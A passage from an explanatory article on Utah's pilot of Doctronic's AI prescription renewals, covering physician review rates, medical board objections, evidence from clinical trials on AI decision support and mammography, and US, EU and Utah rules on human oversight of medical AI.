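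The AI also seems cautious. Physicians thought it could have approved 31% of the cases it sent them, or about 9% of all requests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state calls this caution "appropriate and welcome" and is in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would save physicians' time, but the 250 reviews would then cover only an earlier version. The additional renewals approved by a less cautious system would be the doubtful ones, so physicians should review a new batch of these before the AI sends them on its own.

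### Objections from physicians

In April 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension. They had learned of it only after it started. They objected on medical grounds that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a physician may need to adjust the dose, check for side effects and ask whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this review could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

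The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that physicians were still approving every renewal, that the AI asks about side effects and interactions, and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals. The first point is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't address objections to later phases. The requirement for regular visits is a better reply, though its strength depends on how many renewals the AI may issue between visits. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

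Other physicians want conditions on AI prescribing rather than a halt. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but thinks it should meet standards like those for physicians. In a commentary described by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford worries that vendors can substantially change a system after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again.

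### Ratings and patient outcomes

Even perfect agreement between Doctronic and its physicians would not show that patients do better. Expert ratings can mislead because they are a stand-in for patient outcomes, as a laboratory value can be in a drug trial.

Flecainide, one of two drugs that Utah removed from Doctronic's list, is a well-known example. Physicians once gave it to heart attack survivors because it suppressed irregular heartbeats that can precede sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (1991), 63 of 755 patients who took flecainide or a similar drug died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. Before the trial, a panel of cardiologists would probably have approved many such prescriptions and agreed closely.

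*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) measured both ratings and patient outcomes for AI Consult, a language model tool tested at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool checks what a clinician has entered in the record and warns of possible mistakes. Because the clinician writes first, they are less likely to defer to the AI than a physician approving its draft, although they may still accept a bad warning. OpenAI supplied the model and took part in the study.

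The study covered 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with or without the tool, and a panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. However, the physicians rated the written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve the ratings more than it improves the care.

Patients' own reports were less conclusive. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because most primary care patients recover anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, a trial needs this many patients in each group:

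$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.043 \times 0.957 + 0.038 \times 0.962]}{(0.043-0.038)^2} \approx 24{,}400$$

That is nearly 49,000 patients in total, more than the number of visits in the whole study. The trial would need even more patients if it assigned the tool to clinicians rather than to individual patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

Breast screening shows how to test reduced human review against patient outcomes, although the AI there reads images, not text. The Swedish MASAI trial, which reported its main results in *The Lancet* in 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored the mammograms, and most needed only one radiologist, which reduced the number of readings by 44%. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared in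 the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, so less human review did not lead to more missed cancers by the trial's preset margin.

A missed cancer eventually becomes apparent, whatever the radiologists thought of the image, so this result does not depend on experts' opinions. But it appeared more than three years after the last women joined the trial in December 2022. Developers replace language models much faster than that, so a hospital would have to decide whether a trial of an old model provides enough evidence about its successor.

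A study of prescription renewals could produce results sooner. Utah could randomly offer patients either Doctronic or the usual process, then compare missed days of medication, blood pressure and emergency visits over six months. So far, the state has no robust evidence of benefits, and it plans to collect most outcome measures in later phases. The agreement adds two measures in phase three, patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes. Both are useful, but a patient can be satisfied with a quick renewal of a drug she should have stopped taking.

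### What regulators require

US federal law gives software makers a reason to keep a clinician involved. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that advises health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professionals can review the basis for its advice and are not meant to rely mainly on that advice. The law does not require proof that they review the basis. Software that sends a prescription to a pharmacy on its own is hard to fit into this exemption.

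Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether the system is a device that needs Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

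Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible and to help the people overseeing them stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. These duties will not apply to AI in medical devices before August 2027. The article does not set a minimum number of reviews or an error rate.

Utah requires companies to report to the state every month, give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional, and either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has also said that outside evaluators will vet new proposals.

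Every AI renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but in the later phases that physician may not have seen the renewal before it went out. The Doctronic agreement suspends state discipline for physicians who are only the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient, though a patient who is harmed can still sue.
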